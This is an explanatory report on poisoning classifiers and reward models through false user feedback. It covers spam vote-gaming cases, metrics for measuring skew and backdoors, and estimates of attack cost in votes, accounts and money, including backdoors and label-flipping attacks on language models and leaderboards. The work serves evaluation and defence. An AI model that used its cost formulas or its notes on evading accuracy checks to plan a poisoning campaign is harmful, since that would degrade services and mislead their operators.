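# Measuring how easily different classifiers can be skewed by poisoned user feedback

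## How user feedback becomes training labels, and how it is abused

Feedback poisoning is the submission of false labels or votes, through a channel open to users, to change a machine-learning model when its operator next retrains it. The usual target is a classifier, a program that sorts items into a few categories, such as emails into "spam" or "not spam" and comments into "acceptable" or "abusive". Operators of large services cannot check every item by hand, so they collect judgements from users through "report spam" buttons, content flags, star ratings and thumbs up or down. This gives them many labels at little cost, but anyone with an account can supply the labels, including people who would profit from a worse classifier.

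Most publicly documented campaigns to poison user feedback involve email, where filters have long learned from users' clicks and spammers have a commercial reason to interfere.

### From a click to a new version of the filter

A classifier of this kind learns from examples, each of which pairs a message with a label, the category that a person or another program has assigned to it. Together, the examples form the training set, and N is their number. A training procedure adjusts the classifier until its output matches the labels as closely as possible. The trained classifier gives any message, including a new one, a score between 0 and 1, and the filter sends messages that score above some cut-off to the junk folder. If all possible messages are points on a map, the decision boundary is the line where the score equals the cut-off, with junk on one side and the inbox on the other. Retraining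 runs the procedure again on a training set that has grown or changed, which redraws the boundary.

SpamBayes, an open-source email filter, gives each word a spam score based on how often the word occurs in spam and in other mail, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020). In simplified form, the score is s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of good messages that do. If the training set holds 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 good ones, and "refinance" occurs in 80 of the spam messages and 20 of the good ones, the word's score is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.02), or 0.80. The filter then combines the scores of all the words in a message.

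When someone finds a newsletter about mortgages in the junk folder and clicks "Not spam", the message moves to the inbox immediately. The click also trains Gmail's filters for the future, according to a post on Google's official Gmail blog (Somanchi, 2015). To train on the click, the provider has to keep a record that links the message's features (its words, headers and sender address) to the new label.

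*How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, published on Securelist, describes a working pipeline of this sort at the security company Kaspersky. With clients' consent, Kaspersky's product sends message headers and verdicts to a cloud service. The company stores them in a repository and uses them for training, with the headers as examples and the verdicts as labels. The verdicts come from Kaspersky's own anti-spam engine, but a pipeline like this can also use users' clicks as labels.

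The record enters the next round of training as part of a batch. *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) describes this step for naive Bayes filters, word-counting models that roughly include SpamBayes. The operator starts with one model of good mail and one of spam, then adds a batch of samples that it treats as labelled spam. The batch may contain real spam, an attacker's samples or both. The operator knows which samples are new when it retrains a filter, but when it trains one for the first time, any attack samples are scattered among the clean ones.

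In the SpamBayes example, the newsletter raises the count of good messages containing "refinance" from 20 in 1,000 to 21 in 1,001, and the word's score falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Once the operator has tested and released the new version, that click very slightly affects how mail is filtered for people who never saw the newsletter.

*Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (Kumaran, 2022) calls user feedback "key" to Gmail's filtering, but the filters also look at the sender's IP address and domain and at whether bulk senders have authenticated themselves. *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), by Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, describes Gmail's system in 2018 as a combination of a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some undisclosed parts. A false vote might affect several of these components at once, or hardly affect some of them.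 Neither Kumaran nor Bursztein says how much weight each signal or component gets.

### False labels and disguised messages

A poisoned label is a training label that an attacker supplied or changed. The poison count, k, is the number of such labels that reach training, and the poison fraction is k divided by N. Votes that the provider discards do not count towards k, so k can differ considerably from the number of false clicks.

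An attacker can poison labels in two ways. A label flip changes the label of an example already in the training set, while a label insertion adds a new example with a false label. In the SpamBayes example, if an attacker inserts 60 spam messages that contain "refinance", all labelled "not spam", the good pile grows to 1,060 messages, 80 of them with the word, and the score falls from 0.80 to 0.51. If the attacker instead flips 60 of the existing spam messages with the word, the good pile ends up the same, but the spam pile shrinks to 940 messages, 20 of them with the word, and the score falls to 0.22. In both cases k is 60 and the poison fraction is about 3%. Flipping lowers the score more because each flip removes a true example of spam as well as adding a false example of good mail. Results reported as "3% poison" are therefore hard to compare unless the poisoning method is also given.

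The effect of a false "not spam" click depends on the pipeline. If the provider had already stored the message as spam because the filter classified it that way, the click flips the label. If only messages that users vote on enter the training set, the click adds the message with a false label. A spammer who sends mail to accounts he controls and then votes on it chooses both the content and the label of the training example.

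An attacker can poison the training data even when every label is honest. In the "dictionary attack" on SpamBayes that the 2020 survey describes, the attacker sends spam containing a very large set of words. Training on these messages, correctly labeled as spam, raises the spam score of every word in the set, so ordinary mail that uses those words starts to look suspicious.

Evasion is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker changes the input instead of the model. *POISED* (2017), a study of spam detection on Twitter, distinguishes poisoning, which happens while the classifier is training, from evasion, which happens once it is in service. Bursztein describes a Gmail spammer who noticed that when the same attachment part appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one, so he added an invisible first part full of reputable domain names. This trick could help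 only the messages that carried it, whereas a successful campaign of false votes would help even undisguised spam until the operator retrained on cleaner data or otherwise repaired the model.

### Passing bad content and penalising good content

People who submit false feedback have one of two opposite aims, which Bursztein calls model skewing and feedback weaponization. In model skewing, the attacker tries to shift the classifier's boundary so that bad content passes as good, for example by voting "not spam" on spam. In feedback weaponization, the attacker reports good content as abusive so that the system penalises it. The motive may be to harm a competitor, act on a grudge or cover the attacker's tracks. In a spam filter, skewing increases misses (spam that reaches the inbox), while weaponization increases false alarms (good mail that lands in the junk folder).

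Bursztein reports "countless" cases in which attackers used fake feedback to boost other people's legitimate content, either to hide their own activity among it or to get its owners punished.

His main example of weaponization is from 2017, when a group of users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings on CNN's app in the Play Store and the App Store to sink its ranking. It is unknown whether either store retrained a classifier on those ratings, so the case is better evidence of the motive for such abuse and its volume than of any effect on a model.

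*SpamDam* (2024) presents a detector for spam text messages that learns partly from reports people post on social networks. Its developers considered an indiscriminate attack, meant to raise errors in general, in which an attacker with perhaps hundreds of accounts reports harmless messages as spam. At the poisoning levels they considered practical, recall (the share of real spam that the detector catches) fell by at most 1.60%, and the false alarm rate hardly changed. They also described a targeted attack, in which the false reports share a pattern with the messages of chosen victims, so that the detector learns to treat those victims' legitimate messages as spam.

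Kaspersky's researchers tried a targeted attack on DeepQuarantine, a neural network in their own anti-spam product that holds back suspicious mail for a second look. They imagined an attacker who wanted a rival company's email held, and added fake headers in the style of that company's mail to the training data, all labelled "spam". Once the fakes exceeded 5% of the data, the model strongly tended to quarantine the company's real mail. Its overall recall and precision (the share of its spam verdicts that are correct) barely changed, so an operator judging it by those two figures would have released the poisoned version.

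Poisoning 5% of a training set of 100 million emails would take more than five million fakes, which Kaspersky's researchers thought their monitoring would probably notice. They then added a backdoor, a learned response that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker planted, which needed only 0.1%. Securelist calls the first experiment "model skewing" because the classifier's boundary moves, but under Bursztein's division it is weaponization because the aim is to get good mail blocked. Studies can therefore use different names for the same attack.

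Targeted attacks may well be far more effective than indiscriminate ones, but the two sets of results do not establish this because the teams used different models, data and measures of harm. In Kaspersky's case, the attacker also cast no votes. The attacker sent messages designed to get false labels, which the company's engine then supplied.

### Documented campaigns

In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen, a Connecticut resident who had settled an earlier spam suit with the company for $2 million, and several other defendants. In *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), Microsoft's general manager for safety services alleged that the defendants had opened millions of accounts on Hotmail, the company's webmail service, and hired people to mark spam by hand as legitimate mail. Scarrow called this part of one of the largest spam attacks on Hotmail. *Microsoft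 Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (Claburn, 2010) reports that Microsoft also accused the defendants of joining two of its reporting programmes under false pretences to obtain detailed data about their own mail. That data would have let them see how their messages fared.

Microsoft alleged that the defendants moved up to 200,000 of their own messages a day from junk folders into inboxes, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters*. An associate of Mizhen then contacted Microsoft and argued, citing the statistics, that the messages could not be spam because so many people were moving them out of junk folders. Microsoft unblocked the mail. The false votes therefore seem to have worked at least partly by persuading staff, and it is unclear how far retraining alone would have shifted the filter. This account also rests on Microsoft's allegations, and Mizhen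 did not respond to MediaPost's request for comment. Virus Bulletin (2010), a trade publication on malware and spam, treated the episode as a warning to developers of any filter that learns from "spam" and "not spam" marks.

A year later, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) showed in *Spam or ham?* that the practice went well beyond one defendant. They studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider, where bots in control of compromised accounts voted "not spam" on incoming spam, so the addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer. They called this "vote gaming", and their detection method flagged 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts. *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, Ramachandran's dissertation (2011), lists vote gaming among several ways to defeat filters that rely on a sender's reputation, along with sending from hijacked blocks of IP addresses.

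The 1.1 million figure is a count of accounts. Calculating the number of poisoned labels would require knowing how many votes each account cast and how many of those votes the provider used. The figure also doesn't measure how much additional spam got through.

Bursztein writes that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups report massive amounts of spam as "not spam", and that there were at least four large-scale attempts to skew Gmail's classifier between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. He does not give the number of false reports, the number of honest reports received alongside them, or the share of the attackers' mail that reached inboxes before and after. Without those figures, an "attempt" could be anything from a campaign whose reports Google discarded entirely to one that shifted the classifier's decision boundary for weeks. He recommends several safeguards,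 including a limit on how many examples any one user can contribute.

Gmail's overall error rates can't show whether one group's messages started getting past the filter. In 2015 Somanchi reported that spam made up less than 0.1% of the mail in the average inbox, and that the rate of wanted mail going to the spam folder was under 0.05%. If the group sent a small enough share of all mail, these averages could stay at that level even if its messages went from mostly blocked to mostly delivered.

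Since then, a related practice has become an open business. Email "warm-up" services connect a customer's new address to a network of mailboxes that exchange artificial messages, open them, reply to them and move them out of the spam folder. Moving a message out of spam sends the same "not spam" signal as in the earlier cases, and is meant to build the sender's reputation before bulk mailing begins. The services aim to skew the filter, although they may shift a score attached to a domain rather than a boundary learned from message content. GMass, which sells bulk-mailing software for Gmail, ran a warm-up network of more than 80,000 accounts until January 2023, when it closed the service because Google had threatened to cut off its access to Gmail's programming interface. Other companies still offer warm-up. Mailwarm advertises more than 50,000 mailboxes and in February 2026 added tools for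 managing many accounts at once, according to the company's own manual, Katim's *Email Warmup Guide*. A competitor, Warmup Inbox, promises in *New Gmail Update* that recipients in its network will mark every warm-up message as "nonspam".

Anti-abuse organisations have become stricter about faked engagement. Spamhaus, which maintains widely used blocklists, says that warm-up tools and faked engagement are among the practices that make bulk "cold email" spam. EmailKarma reports that in late 2025 the industry group M3AAWG named simulated subscriber engagement as one of the most serious violations of its standards. On 3 September 2026 Validity, an email-data company, launched Heatwave, a blocklist of domains that show signs of artificial warming, and said the list already held more than a million. Validity sells reputation data, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large, and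 the number of domains does not show what the fake engagement achieved.

The little evidence on outcomes is anecdotal and unfavorable. The industry blog Spam Resource (2026) describes weekly requests for help from companies that used warming or outreach services and found their domain's reputation worse afterward. These requests are a biased sample, because satisfied customers would have had no reason to write.

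## Measuring how far a classifier has been skewed

To measure the effect of poisoned labels, a tester trains the classifier once on clean data and once on data that includes them, then runs both versions on the same test set. The test labels have to be correct, which is hard to ensure when an operator's labels all come from users. If false votes also reach the test set, a skewed classifier will score well because its outputs match them.

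### What each measure captures

Suppose an operator tests a spam filter on 10,000 messages, 4,000 of them spam. One group sent 200 of the spam messages, and it has been voting "not spam" on its own mail. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Measure | Formula | Clean filter | Poisoned filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | correct verdicts / all messages | 98.5% | 97.9% | −0.6 points |
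| False negative rate | spam passed / all spam | 120 / 4,000 = 3.0% | 180 / 4,000 = 4.5% | +1.5 points |
| False positive rate | good mail blocked / all good mail | 30 / 6,000 = 0.5% | 30 / 6,000 = 0.5% | 0 |
| Attack success rate | group's spam passed / all the group's spam | 30 / 200 = 15% | 90 / 200 = 45% | +30 points |
| Mean spam score, group's mail | sum of scores / 200 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.25 |

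The drop in clean accuracy is a suitable measure of an indiscriminate attack, but it can miss a backdoor. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits, which lowered a linear model's accuracy by 7 points. They also planted backdoors by stamping a small white square on some training images and relabelling them. The backdoors worked on 97% to 100% of stamped test images, yet clean accuracy fell by less than one point in 16 of 18 trials.

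Per-class error is the share of a class's test items that the model assigns to another class. In a spam filter, the two per-class errors are the false negative rate, which model skewing raises, and the false positive rate, which feedback weaponization raises. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) links these errors to attackers' aims. An "integrity" attack is meant to cause false negatives, while an "availability" attack causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable.

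Both rates depend on where the operator sets the cut-off. SpamBayes has two cut-offs and a third verdict, "unsure", so Huang and colleagues made two counts of misclassified good mail, one of mail marked "spam" and one of mail marked "spam" or "unsure". The second count can make the same attack look much more damaging.

Poison can also lower one error rate while raising the other, so an operator who watches only false alarms could think a poisoned classifier has improved. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection*, Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues (2026) relabelled some examples of hostile network traffic as harmless, then trained a small quantum-computing classifier to spot hostile traffic. With 5% of the hostile examples relabelled, the classifier caught every attack in the test set and raised false alarms on 11.1% of harmless traffic.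 With 15% relabelled, it missed 38.7% of attacks, but false alarms fell to 2.8%.

The attack success rate suits targeted attacks and backdoors, but studies calculate it with different denominators. In their label-flipping test, Ajmal and colleagues divided by all hostile test samples, including any that a clean model would miss. Other studies count only the inputs that the clean model classifies correctly, which can give a different rate for the same pair of models.

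When an attack targets a single input, each trained model either misclassifies that input as the attacker intended or does not, so measuring a success rate requires training the model repeatedly. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, ran 900 such attacks on an image classifier, each with eight training runs. The attacks slightly altered training images without changing their labels. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the attacks succeeded in every run and 17.4% succeeded in less than 40% of runs. An average over targets is therefore a poor guide to how safe any particular target is.

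The shift in score is the poisoned model's mean score on the target inputs minus the clean model's. It measures changes even when they are too small to alter a verdict. If a spam filter has a cut-off of 0.5, a message whose score falls from 0.80 to 0.55 stays in the junk folder, but the next batch of false votes has to lower the score only slightly more to release it. Similarly, the margin between answers scored by a chatbot's reward model can change while the model's accuracy stays the same.

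A margin is the distance between a score and the cut-off. Ajmal and colleagues report the median margin over correctly classified samples. This describes a single model well but measures skew poorly, because it leaves out the inputs that the attack has already pushed across the cut-off. A tester should average the signed margin over all the target inputs. Scores from different kinds of classifier also have different scales, so a shift of 0.25 in one filter may mean more or less than the same shift in another.

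### Why accuracy can miss a successful attack

Overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each class, weighted by each class's share of the test data. Suppose an attack changes verdicts only on a class with share β, and raises the error rate on that class from e₀ to e₁. Overall accuracy then falls by β × (e₁ − e₀). Since an error rate cannot rise by more than 100 points, overall accuracy cannot fall by more than β.

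The same arithmetic applies to any group of inputs. In the spam example, the group's mail makes up 2% of the test set, so even a completely successful attack would lower accuracy by at most 2 points. The 30-point rise in the attack success rate lowered it by 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points.

In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at intersections in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%. He then relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, which he reports as a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Over three training runs, the poisoned network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6%, the same as the clean network's.

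The 0.5% rate makes the attack look smaller than it was. The training set held only about 182 trucks, so the 48 flips changed about 26% of the truck labels. Changing the same share of the car labels would have taken roughly 1,500 flips. The 0.5% is also a share of all the recordings, including those set aside for testing, so the poison fraction in the training set was probably nearer 0.7%.

Flipping more labels did not help the attacker. The success rate with 96 flips was 94.9%, so the experiment shows that 48 flips were enough but not what the minimum was. Dahme also reports a result for 192 flipped truck labels, which is more than the training set seems to have contained, so at least one of the counts must be wrong.

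The unchanged accuracy is puzzling as well. If the clean network had recognised nearly all the trucks, losing them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points (2.7% of 95.7). Perhaps it already recognised few trucks, or perhaps gains on other vehicles or chance differences between runs offset the loss. Dahme does not report the clean network's accuracy on trucks, and gives its rate of truck-to-car errors only as "≈0%". So low a rate would be surprising, because a program that answered "car" every time would score about 84.4%, only 3.2 points less than the clean network, and networks trained on such lopsided data tend to err towards the common class.

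Dahme presents the β bound as valid for any model and any attack, but it covers only the accuracy lost on the target class. An attack that also damages other classes can reduce overall accuracy by more than β. Dahme also defines β as the target class's share of the training data, but the bound depends on its share of the test data. Testers can therefore make damage to the target class easier to notice by balancing the test set. With equal numbers of all six vehicle types, β for trucks would be 16.7%, and misclassifying nearly all of them would be hard to overlook.

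### Subtracting the errors that were already there

In the spam example, the poisoned filter passes 45% of the group's spam, while the clean filter passed 15%. The poisoning accounts for the other 30 percentage points, or 60 messages out of 200. Reporting 45% as the effect would count 30 messages that would have reached inboxes anyway.

Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, found that this correction can remove almost all of a reported effect. They studied text-classifier backdoors triggered by a writing style, such as that of poetry or the Bible. On a hate-speech dataset, one poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen answer for 90.0% of texts rewritten as poetry, but a clean model did so for 88.6%, so the backdoor added about 1.5 points. When the trigger was based on sentence structure, the rates on film reviews were 98.2%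 for a poisoned model and 25.5% for a clean one, a difference of about 73 points.

Attacks appear to succeed so often on clean models partly because the rewriting produces odd text that any model might misread, and partly because it sometimes changes the meaning, making the attacker's label correct. Shen and colleagues propose measuring attack strength by the absolute difference between the success rates on poisoned and clean models. A signed difference is safer, because an attack that lowers the success rate would otherwise look effective. The clean rate also limits the difference, since poisoning can add at most 11.4 points to a clean rate of 88.6%.

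*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) defines two measures that subtract the clean model's error rate from the poisoned model's. Target damage is the difference on the chosen group, and collateral damage is the difference on everything outside it. Together they show how large an attack's effect was and how well it was confined to the group. In one experiment, 126 poisoned images produced an error rate of 74% on one group of images, while accuracy on the rest stayed close to the clean model's. The 74% is a raw error rate, so the target damage was 74% minus the clean model's error rate on that group.

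Measuring a backdoor's effect requires a second control, which is the poisoned model's error on the same inputs without the trigger. Dahme gave the network truck recordings in an image-like form and added a bright patch to the poisoned ones. The network then classified 94.9% of test trucks as cars both with and without the patch, so the false labels caused the errors and the patch had no effect.

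### How many test items and training runs a result needs

A measured drop can come from the choice of test items. Both versions of a classifier are tested on the same items, so the informative ones are those on which their verdicts differ. Suppose retraining in the spam example turned 80 correct verdicts into errors and corrected 20 errors. The standard error of the drop is then about √(80 + 20) / 10,000, or 0.1 points, and the 0.6-point drop is six times as large. Treating the two accuracies as if they came from separate tests would nearly double the standard error, which is why *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends the paired calculation wherever practical.

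*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula for the number of items needed to detect a drop in accuracy between two versions. At the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), it comes to roughly 7.85 × d / δ², where d is the share of items on which the two versions disagree and δ is the size of the drop. In the paper's example, telling 65% accuracy from 60% takes 1,028 shared items. If two versions of a filter disagree on 2% of messages, detecting a drop of half a percentage point takes about 6,300.

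Khan and Abusaqer tested on 2,000 images and trained each model once. On pictures of clothing, their random forest (a vote among many decision trees) lost 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 points of accuracy with 5%, 10% and 20% of labels flipped. These losses could easily be noise, because each accuracy measurement has a standard error of about 0.8 points and the losses shrink as the share of flipped labels grows.

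When an attack targets a rare class, only the test items in that class measure its effect. Dahme's percentages imply that the test set held about 39 trucks, so each truck changes the error rate by 2.6 percentage points. If 37 of 39 trucks are misclassified, the 95% interval for the error rate runs from about 83% to 99%. Even a clean network that made no truck-to-car errors on 39 trucks could have a true error rate as high as 9%. The attack's effect is far larger than this uncertainty if the clean rate was close to zero.

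Results also vary between training runs, because the random seed sets a model's starting point and often the order of the training examples. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, separate this variation from the noise due to test items, and point out that a larger test set reduces only that noise. Among 1,000 copies of a small image classifier that differed only in their seeds, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.36 points. For language models on three tasks, the standard deviation was 0.21, 0.49 and 6.1 points.

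At the same settings as before, each version needs about 15.7 × s² / δ² runs, where s is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the drop to be detected. Halving δ quadruples the number of runs. For reinforcement learning, where runs vary a lot, *What Broke & Why* (2026) puts the requirement at 16 seeds for a difference of 5 points and about 100 for 2 points. In a poisoning experiment, each run should also choose the poisoned labels at random again, so that the result does not depend on a single draw.

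Ajmal and colleagues trained each version of their classifier five times, and the clean version's accuracy had a standard deviation of 8 points. Mean accuracy was 85.5% for the clean version and 90.2% for the version with 10% of the hostile examples relabelled, so poisoning appeared to improve accuracy. By the formula, detecting a real drop of 5 points with that much variation would take about 40 runs per version.

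A "non-significant" drop over two or three runs does not show that an attack did no harm. In one comparison that Knopov and Shvai examined, with two runs per method, the scores differed by 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the 90% interval for the difference ran from −0.032 to +0.043. They recommend choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, then checking that the whole interval lies within that limit in either direction. With a limit of one percentage point and an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no difference, the image classifier would need 33 runs per version, and the most variable language task would need 636.

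## Measuring what the attack costs

A 30-point rise in the attack success rate is far more worrying if 100 false votes can produce it than if it takes a million. The cost of an attack therefore needs a goal to refer to. The basic quantity is k*, the smallest poison count at which a stated success measure reaches a stated threshold:

k* = min { k : M(k) ≥ t }

M(k) is the value of the measure after the operator retrains with k poisoned labels, and t is the threshold. For a spam filter, M might be the attack success rate, and t might be 45%. Studies also measure what an attack requires by poison fraction, votes submitted, accounts, money or knowledge of the model, and the same attack can look easy or hard depending on the unit.

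### Finding k*

A figure for k* is of little use without its threshold and poisoning method. In the SpamBayes example, "refinance" starts with a spam score of 0.80. Lowering it to 0.50 takes 66 inserted messages or 32 label flips, and lowering it to 0.30 takes 205 insertions or 53 flips.

The amount of poisoned feedback an attack needs also varies between targets within one system. Community Notes, the fact-checking programme on X, shows a user's note under a misleading post if a model fitted to other users' ratings scores the note above 0.40. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, estimated the fewest extra ratings needed to lift each note above that threshold. Fewer than ten were enough for up to 31.6% of all notes below the threshold, but for at most 10.7% of notes with below-median scores and 1.0% of those in the lowest quarter. Testers should therefore report the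 distribution of k* across targets. The estimates cover only the core scoring model, without X's other safeguards.

An attack's success also depends on which wrong answer the attacker wants. When Xu and colleagues attacked the same image, poisoning 1% of the training data each time, the success rate varied widely with the target class.

Experiments rarely find k* exactly, because each value of k requires a new round of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), 250 poisoned documents produced a backdoor in language models and 100 did not, so k* is between 101 and 250. More poison does not always have more effect, as Dahme's truck recordings showed, so it is safer to define k* as the smallest tested count from which the measure stays at or above the threshold. Where results vary between training runs, the definition should also give the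 share of runs that must meet this condition.

Sometimes the attacker can vary something besides k, such as the strength of a backdoor's trigger. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) defines a "budget curve", which gives the weakest trigger that achieves a chosen success rate at each poison fraction. A backdoor's k* is one point on such a curve, so it needs to be reported with the trigger's strength.

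### What knowledge of the model saves

An experiment shows only that one attack worked with k labels. A better-informed attacker might need fewer, so a measured k* is an upper limit on the true minimum.

*Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) looks for that minimum in preference data, where each label records which of two chatbot answers an annotator preferred. In the simplest version of its reward model, each answer has a fixed set of numerical features, and training learns a weight for each feature. Let ζ₀ be the list of label changes in an existing attack, with one entry per comparison, and let Φ be the table of feature differences between the two answers in each comparison. In theory, any list ζ that satisfies Φζ = Φζ₀ leads to the same weights. If there are many more comparisons than features, many lists satisfy the equation,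 and a standard solver can find the one with the smallest total change.

The original attack flips 5% of the labels to make a chatbot write longer answers. The solver cut the number of flips by 8% to 13% on a dataset of 73,907 comparisons and by 20% to 30% on one of 160,800. It did not reduce the number of flips on a dataset of 3,820, which had fewer training examples than the models had features.

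Some of the larger saving came from accepting a weaker attack. On the biggest dataset, the best case reduced about 8,040 flips to 5,600, but the model's answers then grew by 27% instead of 55%. The threshold had moved, so the two counts are not values of k* for the same goal. On the middle dataset the effect mostly persisted, which suggests that full knowledge saved roughly a tenth of the flips there. The attacker needs the whole labelled dataset and the model's features to achieve that saving, and someone clicking a feedback button normally has neither.

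### The same attack in different units

The choice of unit can greatly change how large an attack appears. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by showing users two anonymous answers to their prompt and asking which is better. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated false votes using the site's real voting records. In the simulation, it took 557 false votes to push the top chatbot to second place. That is about 0.03% of the 1.7 million votes in the records, but nearly 4% of the 14,514 votes involving that chatbot.

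The site chooses which chatbots answer, so the attacker also had to submit about 35,000 prompts to get answers from the target often enough. Without any defences on the site, the attack would have cost about $440, almost all of it for software to recognise the target's answers. The paper estimates that one proposed defence would add $2.20 per action, or $77,000 for 35,000 actions.

Computing time is a small part of what the attack requires. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) reports that working out the best prompts or nominations for boosting each of 55 chatbots took less than five minutes on one processor. According to the paper, manipulation is feasible on leaderboards with about 100,000 votes, but one with more than five million would probably require more manipulated votes.

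Conversely, an attack can have a large poison count but a low price if the attacker can poison many items at once. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that about $60 would be enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of 400 million captioned images. That is 40,000 images at about 0.15 cents each. The attack would use about 70 times as many poisoned items as the one on Chatbot Arena but cost about a seventh as much, so ranking the two by poison count would misrepresent their relative cost.

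### Votes that never reach training

The attacker also spends effort on votes that never reach training. *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that predict a molecule's properties from a graph of its atoms and bonds. Before training, a program rejects records that are chemically impossible or whose graph does not match the molecule's written formula. The paper measures the loss with an "effective poisoning rate", the number of poisoned records admitted divided by the number attempted.

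For user feedback, the equivalent of the poisoning rate is the number of false votes that reach training divided by the number submitted. "Survival rate" is a clearer name, because "poisoning rate" sounds like a share of the training set.

Four older attacks each tried to poison 10% of the molecular records. On average, between 5% and 26% of their attempts passed the check, so the share of poisoned training data was probably between 0.5% and 3%. Nguyen and colleagues designed an attack with the check in mind, and all of its records passed. A pass rate measured on attacks that weren't designed around the check can therefore lead to a badly overstated estimate of how many records a careful attacker must submit.

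When data passes through several checks, the survival rates multiply. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text posted in web comments would end up in a language model's training data. It found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the data.

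Even this figure depends on what counts as an attempt. Most of those pages have no comment section, and an attacker can skip them with almost no effort. By the same percentages, the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. The estimate also seems to leave out moderation, since Graf and colleagues simulated the posts by replacing comments already on the pages.

### When one vote weighs more than another

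Operators often change the mix of labels before training, which changes how much influence each vote has. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model on "love" reactions, the heart emoji users can add to its chatbot's answers. Users left this reaction on about 0.1% of messages. Meta upsampled these examples until they made up 10% of a training set of one million.

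The upsampling raised the ratio of loved messages to messages without a reaction from 1:999 to 1:9, which gave each loved message about 110 times as much relative weight as in an ordinary sample. A false love reaction therefore has an effect far out of proportion to its share of the traffic. Withholding a reaction has almost no effect, because 99.9% of messages have none anyway.

The number of poisoned examples that one false reaction produces depends on how the training set was built. If Meta copied each loved message about 100 times, one false reaction became 100 training examples. If it instead collected 100,000 different loved messages from a much larger pool of traffic and discarded most of the rest, one false reaction became one example at most. Han and colleagues do not say which method they used. A study should therefore count distinct false reactions and separately state how much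 weight each one had in training.

They also applied no major filtering and kept adversarial examples, because a safety filter had helped only marginally, so the survival rate at this stage may have been high. But influence over the reward model does not translate directly into influence over the chatbot. In the final training, the love score had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety.

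### From poison count to accounts and money

If every vote that reaches training has the same weight, the conversion is:

accounts = k* / (survival rate × votes counted per account)

cost of accounts = accounts × price of one account

The result should be rounded up to a whole number of accounts. "Votes counted per account" is the most votes the operator will count from one account before the next retraining.

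Suppose k* is 250, half of all false votes survive, and the operator considers five votes per account. The attacker then has to submit 500 votes, which takes 250 / (0.5 × 5) = 100 accounts. The 250 comes from the backdoor experiments on language models and the other two numbers are invented, so none of them was measured on a real feedback system.

The best public source for the price is the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI). Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) note in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* that most platforms require new users to confirm a one-time password sent by text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards sell access to phone numbers that can receive these messages, and the index tracks their prices. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, a verification cost $0.26 on average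 in the United States and $4.93 in Japan in the year to July 2025. At those prices, the 100 accounts would cost $26 or $493.

The assumptions about the operator matter about as much as the country:

| Survival rate | Votes counted per account | Votes submitted | Accounts | Cost at US price | Cost at Japanese price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 500 | 100 | $26 | $493 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 500 | 500 | $130 | $2,465 |
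| 0.05 | 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | $260 | $4,930 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | $1,300 | $24,650 |

The number of accounts an attacker needs also depends on which action the operator limits. The Chatbot Arena attack would require 112 accounts if each were capped at five votes, but 7,000 if each were capped at five prompts.

The formula gives the average number of votes that survive. With 100 accounts, that average is 250, so the attacker falls short nearly half the time. For a 95% chance of success, the attacker needs about 108 accounts if votes survive independently, or about 117 if the operator accepts or rejects all of an account's votes together.

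### What the price leaves out

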